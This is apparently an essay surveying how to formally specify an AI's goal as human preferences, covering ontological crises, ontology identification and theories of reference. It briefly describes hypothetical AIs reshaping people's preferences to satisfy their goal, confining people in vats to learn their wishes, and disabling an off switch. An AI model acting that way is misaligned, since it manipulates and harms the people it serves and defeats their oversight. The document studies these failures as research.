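The condition has to cover lotteries as well as certain outcomes. In the earlier holiday example, the traveller's utilities were 1 for Paris, 0.7 for Rome and 0 for the village. A function with the values 1, 0.1 and 0 ranks the holidays in the same order. But an AI that maximized its expected value would exchange a certain trip to Rome for an even chance of Paris or the village, even though the traveller prefers Rome to that gamble.

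In a small enough world, the theorem is easy to prove. Suppose M describes an office with two possible outcomes, a coffee machine and a tea urn, and H consists of Ana, Ben and Chloe. Pref counts how many people favour each outcome. Ana and Ben want coffee and Chloe wants tea, so Pref ranks coffee above tea by 2 to 1, and the theorem holds for any U that scores coffee higher.

H, M and Pref are each a specification, and the proof would still hold if a mistake in any of them led to the wrong drink for the office. H might leave out two night cleaners who both want tea, and including them would make tea win by 3 to 2. The coffee machine might leak, which M leaves out because it records only the drink. Pref gives each person one point, which would be a poor measure of the stakes if Chloe were allergic to coffee while Ana and Ben hardly cared. Utilities don't determine how to weigh one person's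 preferences against another's, so any Pref that covers more than one person has to include a choice of weights.

### The model, the people and the rule

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers a programmer who writes a utility function by hand, assigning a number to each state in the AI's ontology. The programmer has to understand the ontology to do this, which is likely if they designed it but less so if the AI learned it from experience. An AI that can't change its ontology won't be very powerful, so a capable one will probably upgrade or replace the ontology it started with. A theorem about states in the old ontology then needs a translation into the new one, and somebody has to validate the translation too.

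Defining H requires deciding who counts, including whether children and people not yet born do, and giving a formal way to find those people in M.

Pref has to specify a time as well as a method. People's preferences change, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that an AI aligned to a snapshot may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. Updating Pref as people change creates a different problem. Suppose the theorem requires U to match Pref(H) at every moment, and it is easier for the AI to give everyone a taste for tea than to repair the coffee machine. Once it has done so, a U that ranks tea above coffee matches Pref(H) perfectly. *Constructive Alignment* points out that a definition based only on satisfying preferences can't distinguish an AI that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they come to want.

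### Published statements of alignment

Most definitions of alignment leave some part of this theorem unstated. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) borrows a framework from economics, in which a principal delegates work to an agent, and defines misalignment as arising when the AI's objectives are mis-specified or when people and the AI have different information. But an objective can be mis-specified only relative to a correct one, so this definition takes Pref(H) as given. Much of the research on training does the same. Smart and colleagues describe the usual approach as encoding the preferences that people demonstrate into a reward function, on the assumption that an AI can learn human values by observing behaviour, and that assumption is in effect the choice of Pref.

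One more formal attempt treats humanity as a single agent with a utility function U_H and compares it with the AI's function, U_A. It rejects U_A = U_H, because an AI will have preferences about things that don't matter to people, such as details of its own code. It also rejects the requirement that U_A(x) be at least U_H(x) for every x, because the two functions have no common scale. It settles on a condition about order. For any two options x and y,

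if U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y), then U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y).

The formula was meant to make the AI share every human preference and leave it free to choose where people are indifferent, but it does neither. An AI that gives every option a utility of 0 satisfies it, since 0 ≤ 0, so an AI that is indifferent between saving a city and destroying it would count as aligned. Where people are indifferent between x and y, the condition applies in both directions, so the AI must be indifferent too. Replacing both ≤ signs with < fixes both problems.

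The same proposal then drops the assumption that humanity has a utility function, because human preferences are often incomplete or inconsistent. It keeps the formula but uses preference orderings. Where people can't compare two options, the AI may rank them in any order. But if people prefer y to x, z to y and x to z, an AI with a utility function can satisfy the condition only by being indifferent among all three, and no such AI can satisfy the version with strict preferences. Neither version covers gambles, so the holiday function that gives Rome 0.1 would satisfy both.

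The final version no longer assumes that people and the AI see the same options. Each side has a model of the other. The AI must prefer whatever its model of people implies they prefer, and people must prefer whatever their model of the AI implies it prefers. The second condition is there because an AI with a very crude model of people could meet the first one trivially, and nobody could check.

But neither condition requires the models to be accurate. An AI that wants paperclips and wrongly believes that people want them too meets the first condition. If people wrongly believe that this AI wants what they want, it meets the second as well. This version also requires somebody to combine the thoughts of individual people into those of humanity, which by the proposal's own account would probably mean answering many fundamental questions in ethics. The proposal lists the construction of humanity's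 values, which is Pref, as a neglected area of research.

### The regress

Suppose someone has chosen M, H and Pref and proved that U matches Pref(H). *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* distinguishes the gap between a specification and its implementation, which a proof closes, from the "world-spec gap", which the proof leaves open. Here, the proof closes the gap between the specification, Pref(H), and the implementation, U, but does not narrow the gap between Pref(H) and what people want.

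To prove that Pref matches what people want, we would have to write down what people want a second time, as a rule Pref₂, and prove that Pref(H) and Pref₂(H) agree. Pref₂ would then need checking in the same way, and so would each rule after it. This ends only when somebody accepts a rule on grounds other than proof.

The last rule may have no fact to match. On one view, people have no list of true values inside them, and any method of extracting a person's values depends on its designer's theoretical choices. In that case, a choice of Pref is partly a decision, which critics could call unreasonable but not exactly false.

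The regress is less damaging if each step leads to a rule that is easier to judge, and software verification often works this way. Adam Chlipala, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who specializes in formal verification, gives the example of the programming language C. Someone who proves that a C program is correct normally has to trust a formal account of what C means. If they also verify the compiler, which translates C into machine code, they no longer have to trust that account, because any error in it either comes to light during the larger proof or does not matter.

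Defenders of a formal goal can similarly hope that Pref is short enough to review, perhaps a single page, even though no reviewer could read a list of the numbers U assigns to all possible outcomes. A philosopher might approve a principle for deriving preferences without inspecting every preference it yields, just as a mathematician can approve the definition of a prime number without inspecting all the primes.

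This is the best reason for wanting the theorem, but a short Pref may be harder to judge than it looks. "What people would choose if they were well informed" takes only nine words in English, but the formal version would have to define people, choosing and being informed. A reader who agrees with the English has probably filled in those definitions from common sense. A short rule can also be wrong in a great many cases at once. For example, if Pref is "people prefer whatever they choose", it wrongly counts every typing error as a preference.

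*Fake Utility Functions* warns against compressing morality into a simple function. It adds that the only process that reliably reproduces all of a person's moral decisions is that person's morality, so any substitute will need endless patches. A rule that consults people avoids this objection only if it consults the right thing about them. One critic of formal goals proposed asking whether you would expect to remain a good person if you blindly obeyed the formula. The critic expected not to, because human moral judgement relies on recognizing fuzzy patterns that nobody can compress into simple mathematics.

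### Defining the function as the preferences

Another way to simplify the theorem is to define U as Pref(H). The proof is then a single step, because the theorem only states that Pref(H) equals itself. This is reasonable because it removes U as a separate source of error, but whether U captures human preferences then depends entirely on the definition of Pref(H).

It also leaves something to prove, because the definition might not pick out any function. Suppose the office adds juice to the menu and Pref ranks drinks by majority vote. From best to worst, Ana ranks them coffee, tea, juice; Ben ranks them juice, coffee, tea; and Chloe ranks them tea, juice, coffee. Coffee then beats tea, tea beats juice, and juice beats coffee, each by two votes to one. No utility function can represent a ranking that goes in a circle, so "U = Pref(H)" has no solution. A useful theorem would be that Pref(H)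 meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, whoever is in H.

A definition can also pick out a function without giving any way to calculate it. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed setting an AI's goals by reference to a person's utility function. A critic asked how anyone would extract that function, even given a file with the state and connections of a brain's neurons and a simulator that accurately predicts what the brain would do with any sensory input. The critic wanted a construction as well as a definition. Without a construction, the plan relied on a component that nobody knew how to build and that might be as hard as the original problem.

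Kosoy answered that no construction was needed because an advanced AI will receive a mathematical definition of its utility function as input and estimate the function's value, probably by some kind of random sampling. Kosoy's formulation used expected values under the universal prior, which no algorithm can compute exactly.

The 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π has an exact definition, but no computer will ever calculate it by known methods. A reasoner can still assign a probability of one half to the digit being even and make sensible bets. Similarly, an AI could act on its best estimate of Pref(H) and improve the estimate as it learned more about people.

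Kosoy is right that a goal can be well defined without a procedure for computing it, but a procedure would help people check the definition. Programmers test specifications on examples, and if nobody can calculate Pref(H) for even one person, nobody can compare the result with what that person wants. Reviewers could only read the definition and prove general consequences of it. Kosoy also allowed that if an AI design accepts only certain kinds of utility function, somebody would first have to build a way to convert a person's preferences into one of those kinds, which might be very difficult.

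An AI that learns its goal while pursuing it could do harm before it finishes learning. Chlipala imagines one that puts everybody in vats and runs them through virtual scenarios, because that is the quickest way to discover their preferences. If people hate being in vats, Pref(H) should count against the plan. But the AI has to know this before it starts, and the plan is its method for learning what people prefer.

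### Whether anyone can write the goal in advance

That exchange was about a person's utility function, but the LessWrong post *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?* raises the same doubt about any goal concerning the real world, even a terrible one. It considers five ways of giving an AI the coffee function. Four came up earlier: describing coffee in terms of atoms, asking for it in English, rewarding the AI for bringing it, and pointing to a person who single-mindedly pursues it. Unless that person relies on an intuitive idea of coffee, they have to formalize it, which is the original task. The fifth way is to enter the request in a formal language the AI already understands. According to the post, this is even more circular than asking in English, because it also presupposes a formal definition of "I have coffee".

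If all five fail, the post argues, formal results about utility functions, such as those showing that an AI will disable its off switch, don't matter in the real world. Making AI friendly would then depend entirely on training. Any sufficiently coherent agent would still act as if it had some utility function, but its designers couldn't choose which one.

One respondent thought the coffee example was misleading, since a goal for a powerful AI needn't be anything like "get me a coffee". The respondent suggested that maximizing some simple function might secure most of the potential value of the universe. Alternatively, designers could use indirect normativity, which defines the goal as the result of a process such as long human reflection, so nobody has to describe the outcomes. The respondent illustrated this with a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, but conceded that it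 doesn't work.

Another respondent argued that programmers specify goals all the time. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, finds winning moves without understanding what winning means, and ordinary code puts records into databases. The post's author had already excluded such goals because they concern formal systems. The respondent granted that programs whose goals can be specified that exactly tend to have little power to do anything else.

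The physical route is more promising for some goals than for coffee, because "having" coffee isn't a physical property. *Ontology identification* discusses an AI that is supposed to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. A carbon atom counts as diamond if it has covalent bonds to four others, which is a very precise definition. But the AI's representation of carbon atoms may change over time. If it comes to describe matter as quantum fields, the definition refers to nothing until somebody specifies which states of the fields are carbon atoms. So people can write a formal goal about diamonds relative to a fixed M, and the remaining doubt is whether M describes the world.

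Tamsin Leake, who proposed QACI, is much more optimistic about formal goals. Leake argues that there is an objective answer to whether maximizing a formal goal with unlimited capability would produce desirable outcomes, and that the answer doesn't depend on which AI does the maximizing. This is consistent with the LessWrong post, because Leake's argument applies only once somebody has a formal goal. Leake acknowledges that the existing proposals rely on finding formal definitions of concepts such as causality and agency. The doubts raised in the post apply to those definitions.

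The claim also needs a qualification about ties. The coffee function gives the same score to an intact kitchen and a burnt one, so two ideal maximizers could leave the kitchen in different states, and whether the result is desirable would depend on which of them did the job. Desirability is independent of the AI only if all the outcomes tied for the highest score are about equally good.

"Desirable" also needs a standard, which Pref is meant to supply. Even with a standard, there may be an objective answer that nobody can work out, like the distant digit of π. Leake's argument is a good reason to prefer a goal whose meaning stays fixed while AI systems change, but it provides no method for telling a good formal goal from a bad one.

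One critic objected that even the foundations of mathematics might drift as an AI develops, since human philosophers still disagree about them. This objection is weaker, because a formal goal can include the axioms it uses. How the AI interprets the goal in the world is much more likely to drift.

### Leaving people out of the specification

In a 2026 series of posts on the blog *Structure and Guarantees*, Chlipala questions whether a formal goal should mention human values at all. He compares humans to a complex legacy system, meaning old software that nobody designed to be understood. Evolution never favoured values that a computer could easily describe. A more complex specification also makes the proof more complex. If there are N concerns and every pair can interact, the proof may have to cover about N² cases, or a million cases for a thousand concerns.

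He also doubts that individual humans are obviously the right level to choose. Cells make up organisms, and organisms make up societies, and an AI that served one level could produce results that look terrible from another. Someone who formalized alignment 150 years ago might have included only people of their own race.

He hopes an AI would still build detailed models of people, but as an internal part of the system, like the meaning of C in a fully verified computer. An error in the account of C is harmless if the whole computer still meets its top-level specification, because that specification covers what users want. The comparison is weak if the AI's top-level goal doesn't mention people, because an error in its model of them would then be noticed only if it interfered with that goal. Proving that the model is useful for some other purpose wouldn't show that people benefit.

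Chlipala therefore looks for a goal that would cover people without describing them. Only beings with a certain amount of computing power can think about AI alignment. Beings with much more have probably already built self-improving AI, so they face a different problem. He guesses that the period between these two points is short, perhaps a thousand years, so any society that faces the alignment problem should have roughly similar computing power. A society thinks about alignment collectively, but a rule could pick out the kind of individual that makes up such a society.

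The rule he proposes counts something as an individual if it performs well-integrated computation above a minimum scale and its parts work toward the same ends. It always selects the largest such unit in a neighbourhood, so it picks a person rather than their cells or the two halves of their brain. Companies shouldn't qualify, because they are poorly integrated. For example, different teams can carry out a company's strategy differently even after the chief executive has repeated it many times.

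He admits that the rule might wrongly exclude children whose brains haven't developed enough, which could be a reason to lower the threshold or to count predictable development. It might also wrongly include a leading supercomputer. He concedes that setting the threshold to suit beings like us seems to bring back an arbitrary bias toward one kind of intelligence.

The supercomputer is a more serious problem than he suggests. By his own figures, a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations per second and the Frontier supercomputer about 10¹⁸. Any threshold low enough to include the brain also includes Frontier, by a wider margin, and lowering it to include children makes the problem worse. Integration doesn't exclude Frontier either, because he argues that engineers have already achieved well-aligned computation on a scale far beyond anything in biology.

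The rule redefines H in the theorem, but it still needs a model M in which to search for individuals and a replacement for Pref. Chlipala suggests that a powerful AI might reason out what intelligences of a given size want, or follow a principle of noninterference, like the Prime Directive in *Star Trek*. But an AI that strictly followed such a principle would not rescue a drowning person.

The rule moves the validation problem to the threshold and the definitions of "integrated" and "neighbourhood", which somebody has to judge. The first test proposed for the rule is whether it picks out people in present circumstances, and that test relies on a human judgement about who should count. A few general terms may still be easier to examine than a full account of human values. The supercomputer example supports this, since two numbers were enough to find the machine.

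*Paperclips Can't Fight Back*, the third of these posts, argues that the choice of goal may matter less than people think. A competent AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips would also spread flexible intelligence through the territory it controls, because paperclips can't defend themselves against a rival or an unexpected disaster. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a single central mind couldn't respond to distant threats in time. The AI would need many local minds, each adapted to its own surroundings and therefore a distinct individual.

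Chlipala's readers objected that a universe full of minds could still have no value for us. The minds might be in constant torment, if that made paperclips more secure, or they might not be the kind of thing whose welfare matters. One reader found the argument somewhat comforting but would still prefer an empty universe to one full of anxious minds. Chlipala replied by asking for a rigorous definition of torment that would apply to minds unlike ours, and wondered whether any negative reward during an AI's training would count. That question has to be answered before anyone can judge whether his scenario is good. Even then, he argues only that many goals lead to many individuals, and he acknowledges that special consideration for human beings would have to come from somewhere else.

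An earlier post in the series, *Abstraction Boundaries and Bubbles of Legibility*, describes a much smaller case, a factory that AI runs without any people inside. A proof could cover everything within the walls, so people would only have to judge a specification of the factory's dealings with the outside world. That specification would have to cover more than the product, because a factory could make the product correctly while leaking toxic fumes. The post acknowledges that even when human concerns are confined to the outer boundary, "we still need to characterize those concerns properly".

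## What a theory of everything would contribute

The theorem that U matches Pref(H) is about the people in a model M, so M has to contain people and whatever they care about. The office model left out the leak in the coffee machine. Somebody could add the leak, but the model would still leave out the machine's noise, the price of the beans and the farm that grew them.

A theory of everything would leave nothing out. It is a complete formal description of the universe, meaning its laws and its starting state. With such a theory as M, any physical fact that anyone cares about would be a fact about M, and "humans" could denote certain patterns in it. (People who care about God or an immortal soul could object that physics covers neither.)

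The theory might also be short. In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2010) guessed that a program simulating the Standard Model of particle physics together with gravity would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes. He thought the shortest such program might be a tenth as long. An atom-by-atom description of a single office would be far longer, because it would have to list every detail instead of generating it from laws.

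### Locating the observer

Hutter mainly argues that a theory of everything needs more than laws and a starting state. Writing the whole numbers one after another in binary (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on) produces the string 11011100101…, which contains every finite pattern of binary digits. If the universe is finite, we could encode its whole history as such a pattern, so that history would be part of the string. A program of a few lines can print the string, so the program describes our universe perfectly.

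The program is an example of what Hutter calls "a theory of nothing". It's useless for prediction, because we'd have to know where in the list to look. In the decimal version, 123456789101112…, the number 2026 is the 2026th entry, so giving its address means giving the number itself. Similarly, the address of our universe would be as long as its full description.

His remedy is to count the address as part of the theory. Among theories that agree with everything observed so far, he selects the one with the smallest total

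Length(starting state) + Length(laws) + Length(observer location).

The list of numbers has very short laws, but its enormous address rules it out.

For ordinary physics, the address is short. Each bit can halve the number of candidates, so singling out one site among N takes about log₂ N bits. Three bits are enough to pick out one of the solar system's eight planets. If Mercury is 000 and Venus is 001, Earth is 010. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, so the Sun's number is about 75 bits long, and doubling the number of stars would add only one bit. Picking one person out of seven billion takes another 33 bits. The total is 111 bits, or about 14 characters of text, compared with 160,000 bits for the ten pages of physics.

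This is why science could move people away from the centre of the world with so little added complexity. A model with the Sun at the centre needs an extra calculation to reproduce what astronomers see from Earth, and that calculation counts as part of the observer's location. The model is better as long as it removes more complexity from the laws than it adds to the observer's location.

But the 111 bits cover only the index numbers. Numbering the stars by age, as Hutter suggests, requires a rule that finds stars in the program's output, and the 33 bits for a person require a rule that finds people. In a theorem about Pref(H), the rule that finds people is the definition of H. Hutter notes that coordinates in space and time would also work. By a rough calculation, about 330 bits would pick out one cubic metre and one second in the observable universe. Using coordinates avoids defining a star,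 but it doesn't specify what in the region is a person.

In the formal version of the theory, a program q generates the universe, and a second program s reads the universe and prints what one observer sees. Hutter uses a video camera as the observer to avoid modeling a human. The best complete theory is the shortest pair (q, s) whose output matches the camera's entire recording so far. The recording determines the camera's location, so nobody has to know it beforehand. The pair can then be used to forecast what the camera will record next.

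### A program that runs every universe

Hutter also considers a program, based on an idea of Jürgen Schmidhuber's, that generates every computable universe. It alternates among all possible programs, running each a little further every time, so a program that never stops can't hold up the others. The generating program is short, and if our universe is computable, its output includes our universe.

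The program that runs every universe also includes universes that match ours up to tonight and then differ in every computable way, so on its own it predicts nothing. To get a prediction, we have to specify the program q that generates our universe. The total length is then the length of q plus a constant for the machinery that runs everything. If we add any theory physicists discover to the program that runs every universe, the combination does almost as well as the theory alone, but never better.

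Hutter uses this multiverse to defend Ockham's razor, the principle of preferring simpler theories. He assumes that we are equally likely to be in the universe generated by any program up to some maximum length. Extra bits after the end of a program don't affect what it does, so short programs have many more padded versions than long ones. If the limit is 20 bits, a 10-bit program has about 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions of full length, while a 15-bit program has only 2⁵, or 32. We would then be 32 times as likely to be in the simpler universe. As the limit grows, the result approaches the universal prior. The argument is valid, but it replaces a preference for simplicity with an assumption about how likely we are to be in each universe, which no observation could test.

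### The true theory, current physics or a prior

At least three things could therefore serve as M or replace it: the true theory, the best available physics, and a universal prior over all computable universes.

If we had the true theory of everything, the theorem would be about actual people. But no evidence could establish that a theory is exactly true, because for any theory that fits the past, another fits equally well and makes different predictions about the future.

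Another problem is that if quantum events are truly random, the laws and the starting state only give each possible history a probability, and don't determine that humans ever evolve. Singling out our history takes an additional record of how the chance events turned out. That record is about |log₂ P| bits long, where P is the probability the theory gave to what happened. A thousand coin flips take a thousand bits. Hutter gives the example of a string that begins 110010010000. Recorded as coin flips, it takes one bit per digit, but it is also the start of π in binary, and a short program can print any number of those digits. Schmidhuber has argued that all apparent randomness in physics is likewise generated by a short program. Unless he is right, the ten pages of physics need an enormous supplement before they describe the people on Earth.

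Current physics has the advantage of being available already. Using it as M assumes that its errors don't matter, which is usually true in engineering. But Hutter mentions that the combined axioms of the Standard Model and gravity are probably inconsistent. Physicists can avoid the situations in which the two theories clash, but a proof checker can't. From inconsistent axioms, someone could prove that U matches Pref(H) for every U, including the coffee function.

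Even in a consistent approximation, a small error in the laws or the starting state could grow over 14 billion simulated years until no Earth appears, which would leave H empty. Hutter's method repairs an incomplete theory by adding a table of everything it gets wrong and counting the table's length as part of the theory's length. For a theorem about humanity, the table would probably have to include most of the details specific to Earth.

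With the universal prior, nobody has to know the true theory, as long as it is computable. If the true theory is a program of 160,000 bits, it starts with a weight of only 2⁻¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰. But a rival that treats every observation as a coin flip loses half its weight relative to the true theory with each bit that the true theory predicts correctly. The true theory therefore catches up after about 160,000 bits, or 20 kilobytes, which is less data than a typical photograph contains.

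This solution has other drawbacks besides its dependence on a programming language. Evidence can never make the true theory more probable relative to rivals that predict the same observations. The rule for identifying people has to work on every program that fits the evidence, however strange, rather than on one known physics. The goal becomes an average of the preferences found in the universes those programs describe, so the definition has to put those preferences on a common scale.

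The prior's most important assumption is that the universe is computable. Hutter argues that even a universe with continuous space can meet this assumption, because a string of digits can record whether there is a particle at each point with rational coordinates, and those points are enough to describe the space. This shows that a continuous universe can be written as a string, but not that a program can print that string, and nearly all infinite strings can't be printed by any program. The prior itself is uncomputable, so it would give no weight to a universe containing a device that calculated it.

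Someone can write down a goal without knowing the true theory of everything. To conclude that the goal concerns actual people, they would still need the premises that our universe is among the hypotheses, that the evidence favours it, and that the rule correctly identifies us in it.

### Carrying a goal into a new ontology

The problem of finding things in an unfamiliar model also arises when an AI replaces one theory with another. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, by Peter de Blanc, gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its goal refers to the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum theory in which atoms are not basic objects, and perhaps do not appear at all, the goal may no longer be defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

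His solution is to translate states of the new model, O₁, into states of the old one, O₀. A map φ takes each state of O₁ to a probability distribution over states of O₀, and the utility of the new state is the expected utility of the old states under that distribution. It is difficult to choose φ without a person to say which states correspond.

De Blanc chooses φ and a second map in the opposite direction so that each model can stand in for the other. To test a pair of maps, one starts with a state in the new model, translates it into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back. The result should be close to the new model's own prediction. The test also runs in the other direction and compares what the agent would observe in each state. De Blanc measures each mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution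 approximates another, and looks for the maps with the smallest total.

He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It believes that the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand in the rightmost one. Then it learns that there are five. The best of ten runs of the search program gave approximately this translation:

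| New cell | Old cell |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The old utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the new ones are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the agent still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. If the goal had been to stand in the third of the four cells, the new utilities would have been about 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 0. The method would then have given the middle cell half the utility of the one to its right, and the designer might not agree with that.

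De Blanc requires that φ depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labeled. The example works partly because he holds fixed the symbols for the agent's movements and senses, such as "move left" and "see the right end". If those symbols could also be exchanged, a translation that reversed the corridor would fit just as well, and the agent might go to the wrong end.

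De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, it is too slow for large ones, and the search sometimes settled on worse translations. It also relies on the assumption that the two models resemble each other because both describe the same reality. A four-cell corridor resembles a five-cell corridor much more than a world of solid atoms resembles a world of quantum fields.

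### Finding diamonds

An AI with the goal of making diamonds has to find carbon atoms in its model of the world. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, distinguishes two reasons it might fail. The designers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, or they may know but be unable to find the diamonds in the AI's model.

The problem with the model affects AIXI, Hutter's design for an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations. Its designers know that such a program's output predicts the signal from AIXI's camera, but they don't know what anything inside the program means. Arbital describes a hypothetical program that simulates a distant universe, waits for a superintelligent civilization to develop there and gets that civilization to predict the camera's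 signal. To count the diamonds around AIXI, a utility function would have to find the civilization in the simulation, decode its thoughts and locate its concept of diamond. Hutter's complete theory has the same limitation, since it accepts any pair of programs that prints the right recording.

Arbital also considers an agent whose hypotheses are all universes made of indivisible atoms, as in the physics of 1900. Its designers can easily write a function that counts carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. But suppose the agent then sees the results of quantum experiments. It can't conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allow that. The simplest explanation left is that an enormous computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe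 outside the computer, but Arbital doesn't predict what actions it would take.

An agent that gives quantum universes no probability behaves exactly like one that doesn't care what happens in them. Likewise, an AI that used the universal prior would act as if events in uncomputable universes didn't matter.

One natural response is to have the agent redefine its terms when it learns new physics, for example by defining a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons. According to Arbital, there is no known general formula for doing this, and some cases require a judgement about values. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. Whether it counts as carbon for making diamonds depends on what the designers wanted. Arbital compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Any definition of "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities will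 include or exclude chimpanzees, so choosing one means deciding how much they matter. Having the agent ask its programmers would help, but it would also need to find them in its new model.

One commenter argued that the problem is an artefact of the diamond example, which leads people to specify a world by hand. In the commenter's view, an AI that learned from its perceptions what "programmer" means could use the same process to update the meaning when its model of physics changed. This is a good argument against writing an ontology into an AI, but a proof about a fixed formal goal would still need the premise that the learning process attaches the word to the right things. The commenter agreed that getting an agent to care about things in the real world is a problem.

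Arbital suggests restricting the hypotheses to a language with objects, causes and categories that people know how to read. A program could then search for diamond by its structure, looking for objects made of six smaller objects of one kind, six of another and six of a third, with each of the larger objects bound to four others like it in a tetrahedral arrangement. The language would still have to make the natural description of the world the simplest one, because a readable network of causes can also simulate an unreadable program.

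### Whether structure fixes reference

Philosophers of science have long debated how much a description of structure can determine. In the 1920s, Bertrand Russell held that science reveals only the structure of the physical world, meaning how things are related, not what they are. The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that this would leave science with almost nothing to discover.

Suppose we learn only that some relation puts four people in order from first to last. In mathematics a relation is any set of ordered pairs, so all 24 ways of ordering the people qualify, including alphabetical order, order of age and a random shuffle. Any four things can be ordered in this way, so we have learned only that there are four people. William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman concluded in 1985 that on Russell's view "only cardinality questions are open to discovery", meaning questions about how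 many things there are (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, 2007).

People often overstate this result. A theory usually has some words for things we can observe. The structural version of the theory, known as its Ramsey sentence, keeps those words with their ordinary meaning and replaces only the others. Instead of mentioning electrons, it asserts that some kind of thing plays the role the theory gives to electrons. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) points out that a Ramsey sentence does more than state how many things there are, because it also requires the theory to have a model that gets the observations right. Newman's argument shows that the sentence adds only a condition on the number of things to this requirement.

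Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell. Knowing only that some relation has a certain structure is trivial, but knowing the structure of the actual relations among things is not. For example, learning that the people on the bench are sitting in a line and not in a circle is informative, even if we can't tell who is sitting where. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, likewise argues that Newman never showed structural knowledge to be uninformative, and suggests that such knowledge may be the most we can hope for. Neither defence gives us a way to identify the things in a structure from the structure alone.

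Half a century later the philosopher Hilary Putnam used similar reasoning against the view that our words correspond to a fixed world independent of our minds. Suppose "Ana drinks coffee" and "Ben drinks tea" are both true. We can reinterpret the language by swapping the two people, so that "Ana" refers to Ben, "Ben" refers to Ana, "drinks coffee" applies to Ben, and "drinks tea" applies to Ana. Both sentences are still true. This works for any theory and any exchange of objects, provided that every word changes its reference to match. Adding more true sentences can't rule out the new interpretation, because they are also true under it.

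Putnam also used the completeness theorem. Any consistent first-order theory that has an infinite model also has a model whose objects are the whole numbers, if its language has no more symbols than there are whole numbers. A theory about people and planets could therefore be true of numbers alone. Button, in *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments*, defends the mathematics against critics who thought Putnam needed stronger assumptions than his opponents would accept. Proving the theorem requires only a very weak system, and anyone who believes a theory is true already accepts that it is consistent. Button leaves open whether the arguments fail for philosophical reasons.

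The most common reply is that causes connect words to things. "Ana" refers to Ana rather than Ben because she is at the beginning of the chain of events that led people to use the name. Putnam once held such a view, but according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later treated causality as just one more relation. In his view, a causal theory of reference is "just more theory", so the word "cause" in it can be reinterpreted along with everything else.

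In *Putnam's Paradox*, which credits Newman with anticipating the argument, Lewis (1984) answered that this confuses two requirements. The causal theory requires causes to actually connect words to things, rather than requiring an interpretation to make the sentence "causes connect words to things" true. The swapped interpretation can make that sentence true and still fail the theory's requirement. Lewis's answer is convincing, but it means that a fact about the world fixes reference, and no theory can supply that fact by adding sentences about it.

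A causal account of reference may also count too many or too few terms as referring to something. Nineteenth-century physicists explained light as vibrations in a substance called the ether. If "ether" refers to whatever caused the phenomena they were explaining, it refers to the electromagnetic field, although the field is very different from what they had in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Larry Laudan's objection that on this account almost any theoretical term would refer to something.

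Lewis thought the causal theory worked often but not always, and he preferred an account based on the things our words refer to. Most possible collections of objects are arbitrary, such as one containing a sparrow, a left shoe and the coffee in a cup. A few, such as electrons or pieces of gold, share a real similarity that doesn't depend on us. Lewis proposed that these natural collections are more eligible to be what our words mean. The correct interpretation best balances this eligibility against making our beliefs true, and the swapped interpretations fail because they assign arbitrary collections to ordinary words.

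On this view, a theory of everything would help settle what words refer to by identifying the fundamental properties, which Lewis considered the most natural of all. Other things are more natural the shorter the chain of definitions connecting them to those properties. The chains for cats and pencils are long, and physics doesn't supply the definitions in between. Demopoulos objected that theories also contain important claims about relations that aren't natural, and that people can understand a theory without believing in natural relations. Lewis accepted that some ambiguity would remain, because rabbits, brief stages in the lives of rabbits and connected parts of rabbits seemed to him almost equally eligible to be what "rabbit" means.

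## Picking out people inside a formal model of the universe

Even if some fact about the world determines what "person" refers to, a formal goal still needs a rule for finding people in a model. The model's basic objects may be quantum fields or marks on a computer's tape, and none of them is labelled. Researchers have proposed several rules that avoid a physical definition of a person. One rule fits a program to somebody's recorded behaviour. Leake's QACI proposal searches for a computer file that the person used. Infra-Bayesian physicalism treats a person as a computation and works out which computations a universe runs.

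### Fitting a program to a person

Researchers could spend a year recording everything Ana reads on her computer and everything she types, then define Ana as the shortest program that turns the first record into the second. To learn how she would answer a new question, they would give the program the question and read its output. Brain scans could replace the typing. The researchers wouldn't need to know how brains work. They could then build an AI's goal on the program, as Christiano did in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He didn't think his proposal solved the problem of controlling AI, but it was the first precise goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results.

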